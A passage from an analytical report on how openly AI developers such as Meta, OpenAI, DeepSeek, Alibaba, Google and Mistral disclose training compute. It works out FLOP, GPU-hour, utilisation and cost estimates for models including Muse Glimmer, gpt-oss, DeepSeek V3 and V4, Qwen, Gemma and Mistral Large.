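The number of saved checkpoints casts some doubt on that estimate. The team saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 200 steps over the last 5 per cent of pretraining, for a total of 84. These span about 16,800 steps, so all of pretraining took about 336,000. Processing 14 to 16 trillion tokens in that many steps would require more than 40 million tokens per step. Meta used at most 16 million per step for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, Muse Glimmer would have trained on only 5.4 trillion tokens, and its pretraining compute would be below 10^24 FLOP. Larger steps are possible,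 so the ratio may still be right. But even though outsiders can count the model's parameters exactly, they are left with a range of more than three to one.

Muse Glimmer also learned from a teacher model, Muse Spark. Meta saved Muse Spark's predictions during that model's own pretraining, so Muse Glimmer's pretraining needed few or no extra teacher passes. In later stages, Meta ran Muse Spark to score text that Muse Glimmer generated and to produce synthetic data. The estimate excludes all of this teacher compute, as well as the compute used to train Muse Spark.

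On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of a much larger model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active, but no token count, training chips or GPU-hours. Training would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. If Meta used as many tokens as it did for Maverick or Scout, the total would be between 5.5 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it used a similar number.

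*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, describes the model as the August version of Muse Spark with extra safety training. Muse Spark 1.2 has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so a pretraining total for one would apply to both. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

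Meta has therefore resumed releasing weights, but without the GPU-hours and emissions figures that its Llama model cards gave. Those cards listed GPU-hours in a table of energy use and carbon emissions, as an input to the calculation. For both Llama 4 models, emissions come to about 0.27 kilograms of carbon dioxide per GPU-hour. Even an emissions figure for Muse Glimmer, together with the chip type, would have allowed a rough estimate of its GPU-hours.

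### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight mixture-of-experts reasoning models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 5.13 billion active parameters for the larger model and 3.61 billion for the smaller one. The larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, and the smaller one took "almost 10x fewer".

At the 16-bit peak, 2.1 million H100-hours would provide 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what gpt-oss-120b's training compute would be at different utilisation rates. The last column is the number of tokens that would account for all of that compute, calculated by dividing the compute by 6 × 5.13 billion.

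| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 × 10^24 | 121 trillion |
| 30% | 2.2 × 10^24 | 73 trillion |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 49 trillion |
| 10% | 7.5 × 10^23 | 24 trillion |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^23 | 12 trillion |

The usual assumption of 30 to 50 per cent utilisation gives 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But that would require 73 to 121 trillion tokens, two to three times Scout's 40 trillion. "Trillions of tokens" doesn't rule this out, but it would be an unusual way to describe about a hundred trillion. More likely, utilisation was lower or the GPU-hours include work other than pretraining.

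One possibility is that the GPU-hours include reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave the hours in the card's section on pretraining but described them as what the "training run" needed to complete, which could include later stages. OpenAI trained both models to reason with techniques similar to those for its closed model o3, and this training may have used many GPU-hours at low utilisation, as Beam's did. If the total includes those hours, the token column overstates the pretraining data.

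The smaller model has 70 per cent as many active parameters as the larger one, so with the same number of tokens it should need about 70 per cent of the compute, but it took only a little over 10 per cent of the GPU-hours. Either OpenAI trained it on far fewer tokens, perhaps a seventh as many, or used chips far less efficiently when training the larger model, or included work in the larger model's hours that the smaller one didn't need. A token count for each model would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of training data.

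A cautious range for gpt-oss-120b is therefore about 4 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, with the lower half more plausible if the total is meant to cover pretraining alone. This range spans a factor of ten, compared with less than two for Scout. The cost is less uncertain, at about $3 million to $6 million using the hourly prices that Denain and Wu assume.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. It made them by fine-tuning (further training) the two gpt-oss models, so the GPU-hours published for gpt-oss still cover their pretraining.

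OpenAI discloses much less about its closed models. Its 2023 GPT-4 report explicitly withheld training compute, model size and hardware, and o3 earned no compute points in the 2025 Index. The gpt-oss card compares the open models with o3 and o4-mini on many tests, but gives no GPU-hours or parameter counts for o3 or o4-mini. Readers can see that gpt-oss-120b comes close to o4-mini in performance, but not which of the two took more compute to train.

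## DeepSeek: from a GPU-hour account to none

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek went further than Meta or OpenAI and broke down a model's GPU-hours by training stage. Sixteen months later it released a much larger model without disclosing any GPU-hours.

DeepSeek first reported GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model from May 2024 with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. The V2 report gives a rate of 172,800 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800 chip per trillion tokens, compared with 300,600 for DeepSeek's older dense model, DeepSeek 67B. DeepSeek used these figures to show that the new design needed 42.5 per cent fewer GPU-hours, and did not state a total. V2 trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

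### V3's hours by stage

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has this account of its cost:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

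Context extension trains the model to handle longer texts. Post-training here means fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

The dollar figures are the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, not a record of what DeepSeek spent. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek also stated that the total excludes costs "associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see its effect.) One experiment in the report gives an idea of the scale. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tested the method on two models, one about the size of V2 and one much smaller, using roughly 1 trillion tokens, and compared them with 16-bit versions. At V2's rate, the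 larger 16-bit run alone would have taken about 170,000 GPU-hours, more than the 124,000 in the table for everything after pretraining.

The 5,000 hours of post-training probably also exclude the training of a teacher model. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series, which it trained to reason at length, to teach V3, but the table has no line for training that model. R1 itself later turned out to have taken about thirty times as many hours as V3's whole post-training stage.

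### Checking V3's figures

The usual formula gives V3's pretraining compute as:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2,664,000 GPU-hours, so the implied utilisation is 35 per cent. This is the same as for Llama 3.1 405B and well above the 23 to 26 per cent for Llama 4. The GPU-hour figure is therefore plausible for the model's size and data.

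The choice of peak speed matters because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu give for the H800, utilisation is only 23 per cent. If DeepSeek had withheld the token count, an outsider who assumed 30 to 50 per cent utilisation of that peak would have estimated 4.3 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 30 per cent above the formula's result.

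A later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), provides another way to check the hours. It reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens per day when training V3. At that speed, a trillion tokens take 3.7 days, or 180,000 GPU-hours, the same rate as in the V3 report.

DeepSeek also put V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The difference almost certainly comes from attention, which DeepSeek counted for texts of 4,096 tokens. Using the higher figure raises the pretraining total from 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 39 per cent. DeepSeek gave a second utilisation figure of 44 per cent for the same run, which includes attention between each token and the ones after it, though the model never uses it.

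GPU-hours and token counts are more useful together than apart, as a comparison of V2 and V3 shows. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion FLOP per token for V2, so V3 needed about 60 per cent more computation per token. But GPU-hours per trillion tokens rose by only 4 per cent, from 172,800 to 180,000, which means DeepSeek got about 55 per cent more computation per hour from the same type of chip. The V3 report attributes its training efficiency to 8-bit arithmetic and to a schedule that lets chips compute while they exchange data.

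All of these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that its accounts are consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an outside check, using general formulas for training cost to estimate that V3 needed 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. That number of hours is about 10 per cent below DeepSeek's total. The paper's cost estimate of $2.9 million is much further from DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing. The GPU-hour estimate supports the claim that a model like V3 could be trained in the time DeepSeek reported, but it doesn't confirm that DeepSeek's run took that long.

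The real run may have taken somewhat longer than reported. The pretraining total is exactly 14.8 × 180,000, which suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours its chips were in use. If so, the total may omit time lost to hardware failures. That loss was probably smaller than for Reflection's Beam, because DeepSeek reported that it never had to return V3 to an earlier checkpoint and repeat work.

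### R1, V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without any GPU-hours. It added them in September, in the supplement to the version of the paper that appeared in the journal *Nature*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides 147,000 H800 GPU-hours into three parts:

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
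| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero was a preliminary model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, each on 512 chips. Multiplying chips by hours gives the table's GPU-hour figures for the two models.

The $294,000 total covers only the reasoning work, because DeepSeek started from V3's base model. Adding V3's pretraining and context extension brings the total to 2.93 million GPU-hours, or about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning work accounts for 5 per cent. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had prepared for R1 with experiments on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using NVIDIA's older A100 chips, but it did not say how many GPU-hours those experiments took.

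For this kind of training, GPU-hours are the best measure available to outsiders, who can't use the formula because they don't know how many tokens R1 generated during reinforcement learning. Even if the chips had run at their 16-bit peak for all those hours, they would have performed 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. The real figure is probably several times lower, since chips generate text at low utilisation.

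After R1, DeepSeek disclosed less about its training compute. The model card for DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, listed the extra training data but not the GPU-hours. DeepSeek had continued training V3's base model on 630 billion tokens with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 209 billion with contexts of 128,000. V3's context extension had used about 126 billion tokens and 119,000 GPU-hours. That was five times as many hours per token as pretraining, because attention over long texts takes so much computation. At that rate, V3.1's extra tokens would have taken almost 800,000 GPU-hours. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the tokens were used at the shorter context length, but it could still be a fifth or more of V3's total.

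By December 2025 DeepSeek was describing its compute in relative terms. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as for V3 itself. The paper's conclusion attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than leading closed models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and says DeepSeek will use more pretraining compute in future. It gives no FLOP figure for V3.2 or the closed models.

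### V4: settings without hours

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameters and tokens for both, so outsiders can still use the formula:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (outside estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
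| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, as DeepSeek had promised. V4-Flash took about a quarter less than V3, although its base model scores higher than V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests.

The V4 report is detailed about almost everything except the hardware. DeepSeek published the number of layers and experts, the learning rates, the order in which it lengthened the training texts, and the number of tokens per training step. V4-Pro processed at most 94.4 million tokens per step, so its pretraining took at least 350,000 steps. But the report doesn't give the time per step, which Zhao and colleagues published for V3 (19.9 seconds). It gives some delays as percentages, such as a fix for unstable training that made the run about 20 per cent slower whenever it was switched on, but readers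 can't convert these into hours without knowing the normal speed.

The report names no training chip and gives no GPU-hours or cost. It mentions NVIDIA's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips only as hardware on which DeepSeek tested a way of speeding up communication between chips. The reported speed-ups were for running models and for generating text during reinforcement learning, so they don't show which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an analysis of the release, concludes that DeepSeek probably still relied on NVIDIA chips.

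### What the V4-Pro estimate omits

The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out attention. V4 reduces this work by compressing earlier text into summaries, and about half of V4-Pro's 61 layers then select the most relevant ones. For most of the training, each token in these layers was compared with up to 1,024 summaries and 128 nearby tokens. The layers have 128 attention heads (parallel sets of comparisons), each working with lists of 512 numbers. Every comparison takes a multiplication and an addition for each number, and using the result takes as many again:

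4 × 128 × 512 × (1,024 + 128) = 3.0 × 10^8 FLOP per token and layer

Multiplied by 30 layers, and by three to include the backward pass, this comes to about 27 billion FLOP per token. These comparisons therefore add roughly 9 per cent to the formula's 294 billion and bring the total to about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation is rough, since it treats all 33 trillion tokens alike and leaves out the other layers and the work of selecting summaries. Even so, V4-Pro's pretraining probably passed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, although the simple formula puts it just below.

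The estimate also leaves out repeated work. V4's training was less stable than V3's, and DeepSeek had to return to earlier checkpoints when the model's errors suddenly jumped. It didn't report how often this happened or how many steps it repeated. The estimate doesn't cover abandoned runs either. ChinaTalk relays a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025.

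The largest unknown is post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. It also trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning. More than ten of these models then served as teachers for a single final model, which generated its own answers and learned to match the teachers' predictions for each token.

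If the teacher is the same size as the final model, this last step takes 10 operations per active parameter per token, the same as reinforcement learning. For V4-Pro that is 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, about 5 per cent of the pretraining estimate. Training the specialists took additional compute. DeepSeek disclosed neither token counts nor GPU-hours for any of this training, so post-training could have added anything from a few per cent to a large fraction of V4-Pro's total.

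### What readers can no longer work out

| | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.7 × 10^24 with attention | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 1.06 × 10^25 with some attention |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Unknown |
| Length of pretraining | About 55 days | Unknown |
| Utilisation | 35 to 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak | Unknown |
| Rental cost of pretraining | $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour | Unknown |
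| Post-training | 5,000 GPU-hours | Unknown |

Cost is the easiest of these losses to guess at. If V4-Pro's pretraining had run on H800s at V3's speed, it would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But the hourly price and the speed depend on the chip, and moving to unfamiliar hardware could have made training much slower.

Without the utilisation figure, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether its training became more efficient after V3. DeepSeek wrote that it maintained high training efficiency while adding V4's new components. Readers could test a claim like that for V3 by dividing the compute by the GPU-hours, and the comparison with V2 supported it.

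The missing GPU-hours make little difference for pretraining compute, because DeepSeek still publishes the token count. They matter more for post-training, where outsiders have no token count. Reported hours showed that post-training was tiny for V3 and still small for R1. V4's post-training involves many specialists, but no published figure shows how large the stage has become.

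## Developers that leave compute out: Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and others

DeepSeek stopped giving GPU-hours in 2026 but kept giving token counts. Alibaba, Google and Mistral have never given GPU-hours for pretraining their open-weight models, so outsiders have had to estimate compute from whatever else the companies publish. The table compares an early and a recent release from each.

| Release | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip type | Number of chips | Duration | FLOP total |
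|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1 (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemma 1 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Alibaba and Google both dropped the token count. Mistral never gave one for these models, though it has become more open about its chips.

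### Qwen: size and tokens, without hardware

Alibaba's first Qwen report, from September 2023, gave each model's size and number of training tokens but not the chips or hours used. Alibaba continued this practice for two years. The table shows the largest model from each main release in that period, plus Qwen3-Next, an experimental design. In the names of mixture-of-experts models, the number after the "A" is the number of active parameters in billions.

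| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (outside estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B (September 2023) | 14 billion | 3 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen2 72B (June 2024) | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
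| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B (September 2025) | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

Qwen3's largest model took about 40 per cent less pretraining compute than Qwen2.5's, even though Alibaba trained it on twice as many tokens, because the switch to mixture-of-experts cut the active parameters from 72 billion to 22 billion. Readers could not have inferred this drop in compute from the total parameter count, which more than tripled.

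A smaller model from the same generation, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a good case for a more careful estimate. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), a study that fine-tunes it, gives 3.3 billion active parameters and about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Using the rounded "3" in the model's name would lower the result by 9 per cent. The estimate also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is a larger source of error. Alibaba reported using earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3's training. If a model with 72 billion parameters generated them, each trillion took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fifth of Qwen3-30B-A3B's own pretraining. But the whole Qwen3 family shared that data, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that compute to one small model.

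The Qwen3 report gives GPU-hours for a post-training experiment but not for pretraining. Alibaba compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from a larger model took 1,800 and gave better results. The report doesn't specify the chip type for these figures. Alibaba evidently records GPU-hours and is willing to publish them to make a point about efficiency.

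### Qwen's relative costs

When Alibaba mentions pretraining compute, it compares one Qwen model with another. In its launch post for Qwen3-Next, it said the model used less than 80 per cent of the GPU-hours of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 9.3 per cent of the compute of Qwen3-32B, a dense model.

Neither ratio gives a total, but both can be compared with the formula's estimates. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, and if Alibaba trained it on all 36 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-Next's 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP is only 3.8 per cent of that. If "compute cost" means GPU-hours, Qwen3-Next therefore needed about 2.4 times as much chip time per counted operation as Qwen3-32B. The comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B also suggests that Qwen3-Next needed more chip time per operation, since it used 38 per cent of the operations and less than 80 per cent of the GPU-hours.

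This fits the low utilisation of Llama 4 and Beam, which are also mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's software may also have been less well tuned for Qwen3-Next's new attention design. With the two ratios, a GPU-hour total for Qwen3-32B could be used to calculate the total for Qwen3-Next and a minimum for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Alibaba has not published one.

Alibaba's Qwen team published a second comparison in August 2026, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The paper describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. Another 51 billion are in lookup tables, which add almost no arithmetic and don't belong in the formula. The team says the model was trained on a third as many tokens as an earlier model with 17 billion active parameters, using roughly a ninth of the FLOP.

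This ratio is less informative than it looks. The earlier model has 2.8 times as many active parameters and three times as many tokens, and multiplying the two gives 8.5, which is "roughly a ninth". The team seems to have applied the usual formula to both models and published only the quotient. To recover a total, a reader would need the token count of either one, and the paper's main text gives neither. If the earlier model had used 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3, Flash-Next would have used 12 trillion:

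6 × (6 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The figure of 36 trillion tokens for the earlier model is a guess. Flash-Next's total would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP if the earlier model used 20 trillion tokens, and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP if it used 60 trillion.

Oddly, the paper gives precise token counts for its experiments. To test batch sizes (the number of tokens processed per training step), the team trained a small model with 0.89 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens, five times. To test learning rates, it trained a model with 7 billion active parameters on 419 billion tokens, also five times. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the first set and 0.9 × 10^23 for the second. Together, they come to almost half the illustrative total for Flash-Next, and the paper describes many other experiments. For the final run, the paper gives a token count only for the switch to a sparser form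 of attention near the end, which took about 200 billion tokens.

The paper mentions NVIDIA GPUs once in this context, as the hardware the team used to time a piece of attention software. As with DeepSeek's V4 report, that isn't evidence of which chips trained the model.

### Qwen's 2026 releases

Qwen released the weights of its largest open model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, on 12 August 2026, according to its release log. Qwen3.8-Max, the commercial version, launched without a technical report or model card, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The card that Qwen posted with the weights describes the architecture in detail, including 2.4 trillion parameters (95 billion active) and 92 layers with 512 experts each, but doesn't give the token count, chip type or training time.

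Training a model with 95 billion active parameters takes 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. Pretraining would pass 10^25 FLOP at 17.5 trillion tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. At Qwen3's 36 trillion, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25, about twice the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It would be surprising if Alibaba had trained its biggest open model on less data than it used for a 72-billion-parameter model in 2024, so the total is probably above 10^25. But this is inferred from past practice and can't be confirmed from the weights.

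The missing token count also affects other research. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) tries to estimate how often certain rare tokens appeared in a model's training data, partly from traces in the model's weights. Because Qwen3.8 has no published total, the paper reports its results for that model per trillion training tokens. It uses Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens only to give a sense of scale.

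Alibaba then withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model, launched on 16 November, has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only as a paid service. The article contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, which is only partly right. According to its model card, Qwen3.8 was the first "Max" model with open weights, so Alibaba has returned to its older practice after one exception.

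On 4 December Alibaba did release the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 3.8 billion active parameters, so using the 3 billion implied by "A3B" in the formula would understate training compute by more than 20 per cent. With 3.8 billion, each trillion training tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

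### Gemma: chips without time

Google discloses more about hardware. Its four main Gemma reports name the type of TPU (Google's own AI chip) and the number of chips used for each model, but not the training time. Where Google also gives the number of training tokens, readers can estimate the time by dividing the formula's compute total by the combined speed of the chips. The last column gives these estimates, assuming 30 to 50 per cent utilisation of Google's 16-bit peak speeds.

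| Model | Chips | Tokens | Pretraining compute (outside estimate) | Implied time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B (February 2024) | 4,096 TPU v5e | 6 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 to 15 days |
| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 6,144 TPU v5p | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 17 to 29 days |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 6,144 TPU v5p | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 19 to 31 days |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 10,240 TPU v6e | Not given | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens | Unknown |

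Gemma 1 "7B" really has 8.5 billion parameters, which is the figure used here.

Google also set the number of training tokens separately for each model size. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens for the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, respectively. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives 12 trillion for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Islam and Zaman nevertheless gave Gemma 3 no credit for disclosing data size, possibly because Google's totals combine text and images without a breakdown.

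### Why distillation makes the estimate incomplete

For Gemma there is another problem with multiplying size by tokens. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models and all of Gemma 3 by distillation. The student learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to possible next tokens, so Google had to run the teacher over the training text, as Meta did for some of Maverick's data. With the teacher's forward pass included, the compute for each token is:

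6 × student's active parameters + 2 × teacher's active parameters

When distilling a model, a teacher three times the size of the student doubles the total training compute. The standard formula gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens. A teacher with 27 billion active parameters would add 6.5 × 10^23, and one with 100 billion would add 2.4 × 10^24, almost three times the student's own training. Google hasn't disclosed the teacher's size, so there's no way to choose between these figures.

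The extra compute per model would be much lower if Google ran the teacher once, saved its predictions and used them for all four sizes. This is plausible because, for Gemma 3, Google kept only 256 of the teacher's predictions for each token, out of a vocabulary of 262,000, and a list that short is practical to store. But the report doesn't specify whether Google saved the predictions or calculated them during training. If the same TPUs ran the teacher, the times in the table are too short.

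Gemma's numbers don't include the compute used to train the teacher model, which limits how they can be used. A developer with the same chips and the same 14 trillion tokens but no strong teacher should expect a weaker model.

### Gemma 4 drops the tokens

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) still has a table of chips:

| Model | TPU type | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| E2B (2.3 billion effective parameters) | v6e | 4,096 |
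| E4B (4.5 billion effective parameters) | v6e | 6,144 |
| 12B | v4 | 12,288 |
| 26B-A4B (3.8 billion active) | v6e | 6,144 |
| 31B | v6e | 10,240 |

The number of chips is hard to interpret without the type. The 12B model was trained on the most chips, but they are from an older generation, and their combined peak speed is about a third that of the 31B model's chips.

The table's chip counts allow an estimate of training speed, but total compute can't be calculated without the number of tokens or the training time. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the 31B model's chips would perform 2.4 to 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If Google used 14 trillion tokens again, pretraining took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 6 to 11 days. A month of training on the same chips would use three to five times as much compute. The chip count may also overstate the number in use, because Google's system keeps training on fewer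 chips when some fail.

Google does state that it followed "a similar pre-training as Gemma 3", but "similar" is too vague to justify assuming that it used 14 trillion tokens or distillation again. Google also added audio to the data for three of the five models, trained the 12B model to process raw images and sound directly, and set a new cutoff date of January 2025.

The Gemma 4 report also gives no figure for carbon emissions. Google's reports on Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 estimated pretraining emissions at about 131 and 1,248 tonnes, respectively. Those estimates covered whole model families and would have been only a rough guide to compute, but they did increase with the length of training.

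### Mistral: models without tokens

The French developer Mistral at first disclosed almost nothing about training. Its papers on Mistral 7B (2023) and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from a few months later, describe the architecture and test results but give no token count, chip type, training hours or FLOP. The two models share the lowest score in Islam and Zaman's audit. The Mistral 7B paper's acknowledgements thank the cloud company CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, which hints at where Mistral trained the model.

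An outsider can therefore calculate the training compute per token but not the total. Mistral 7B has 7.2 billion parameters, so training it took 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion tokens. Mixtral has 13 billion active parameters and took 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion. Llama 2, released the same year as Mistral 7B, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 1 on 6 trillion, so a reasonable guess at Mistral 7B's total compute could be wrong by a factor of three.

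### An environmental study of Mistral Large 2

In July 2025 Mistral became the first developer in this section to publish a life-cycle analysis of one of its models. It studied Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. By January 2025, training the model and 18 months of use had produced 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. A typical 400-token reply added 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

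Mistral's training compute can't be worked out from its emissions, as Meta's can for Llama, because Mistral combines training and inference in one figure. It attributed 85.5 per cent of the emissions, about 17,400 tonnes, to running the hardware for both. At the 0.27 kilograms per GPU-hour in Meta's Llama 4 model card, that is equivalent to 65 million hours on H100s, more than twice what Llama 3.1 405B took. Mistral Large 2 is less than a third of that model's size, so training can hardly have used most of those hours, and much of the total presumably came from serving users.

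The figure of 65 million hours isn't reliable even as an upper limit, because emissions per GPU-hour depend on the local electricity supply. On a low-carbon grid like France's, the same 17,400 tonnes would correspond to several times as many hours.

Mistral's headline figure combines training and use without giving the share of each. Someone who knew the number of replies could subtract their total and get much closer to the figure for training alone. Ten billion replies at 1.14 grams each, for example, would account for 11,400 tonnes. Mistral proposed three measures that developers could report: the total impact of training, the impact of each additional use, and the share of use in the whole life cycle. It suggested making the first two mandatory and the third optional. Its own headline figure doesn't supply the first measure, and readers would need the third to calculate it.

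The study's figures can't be converted into a FLOP total, but they are still valuable because they cover water, raw materials and hardware manufacturing, which a FLOP total doesn't measure.

### Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3

Mistral disclosed more about its hardware in December 2025, when it released Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. It said it had trained the model from scratch on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the cluster would perform 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day and need two to three days for each trillion tokens. Like Google with Gemma 4, Mistral named the hardware but gave neither the number of training days nor the number of tokens, either of which would have been enough to estimate total compute.

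Ministral 3 is a family of small dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In its January 2026 paper, Mistral explains that it made the 14-billion-parameter model by removing the less useful parts of Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, and training the result to imitate the original. It then repeated the process on the 14-billion model to make the 8-billion one, and on the 8-billion model to make the 3-billion one.

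The paper reports training on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Islam and Zaman may have given no credit for data size because this is a range rather than a count for each model, but it's enough for rough arithmetic. The last column shows how much the teacher's forward passes would add if Mistral Small 3.1 processed every token.

| Model | Student's training at 1 to 3 trillion tokens | Added by the teacher |
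|---|---|---|
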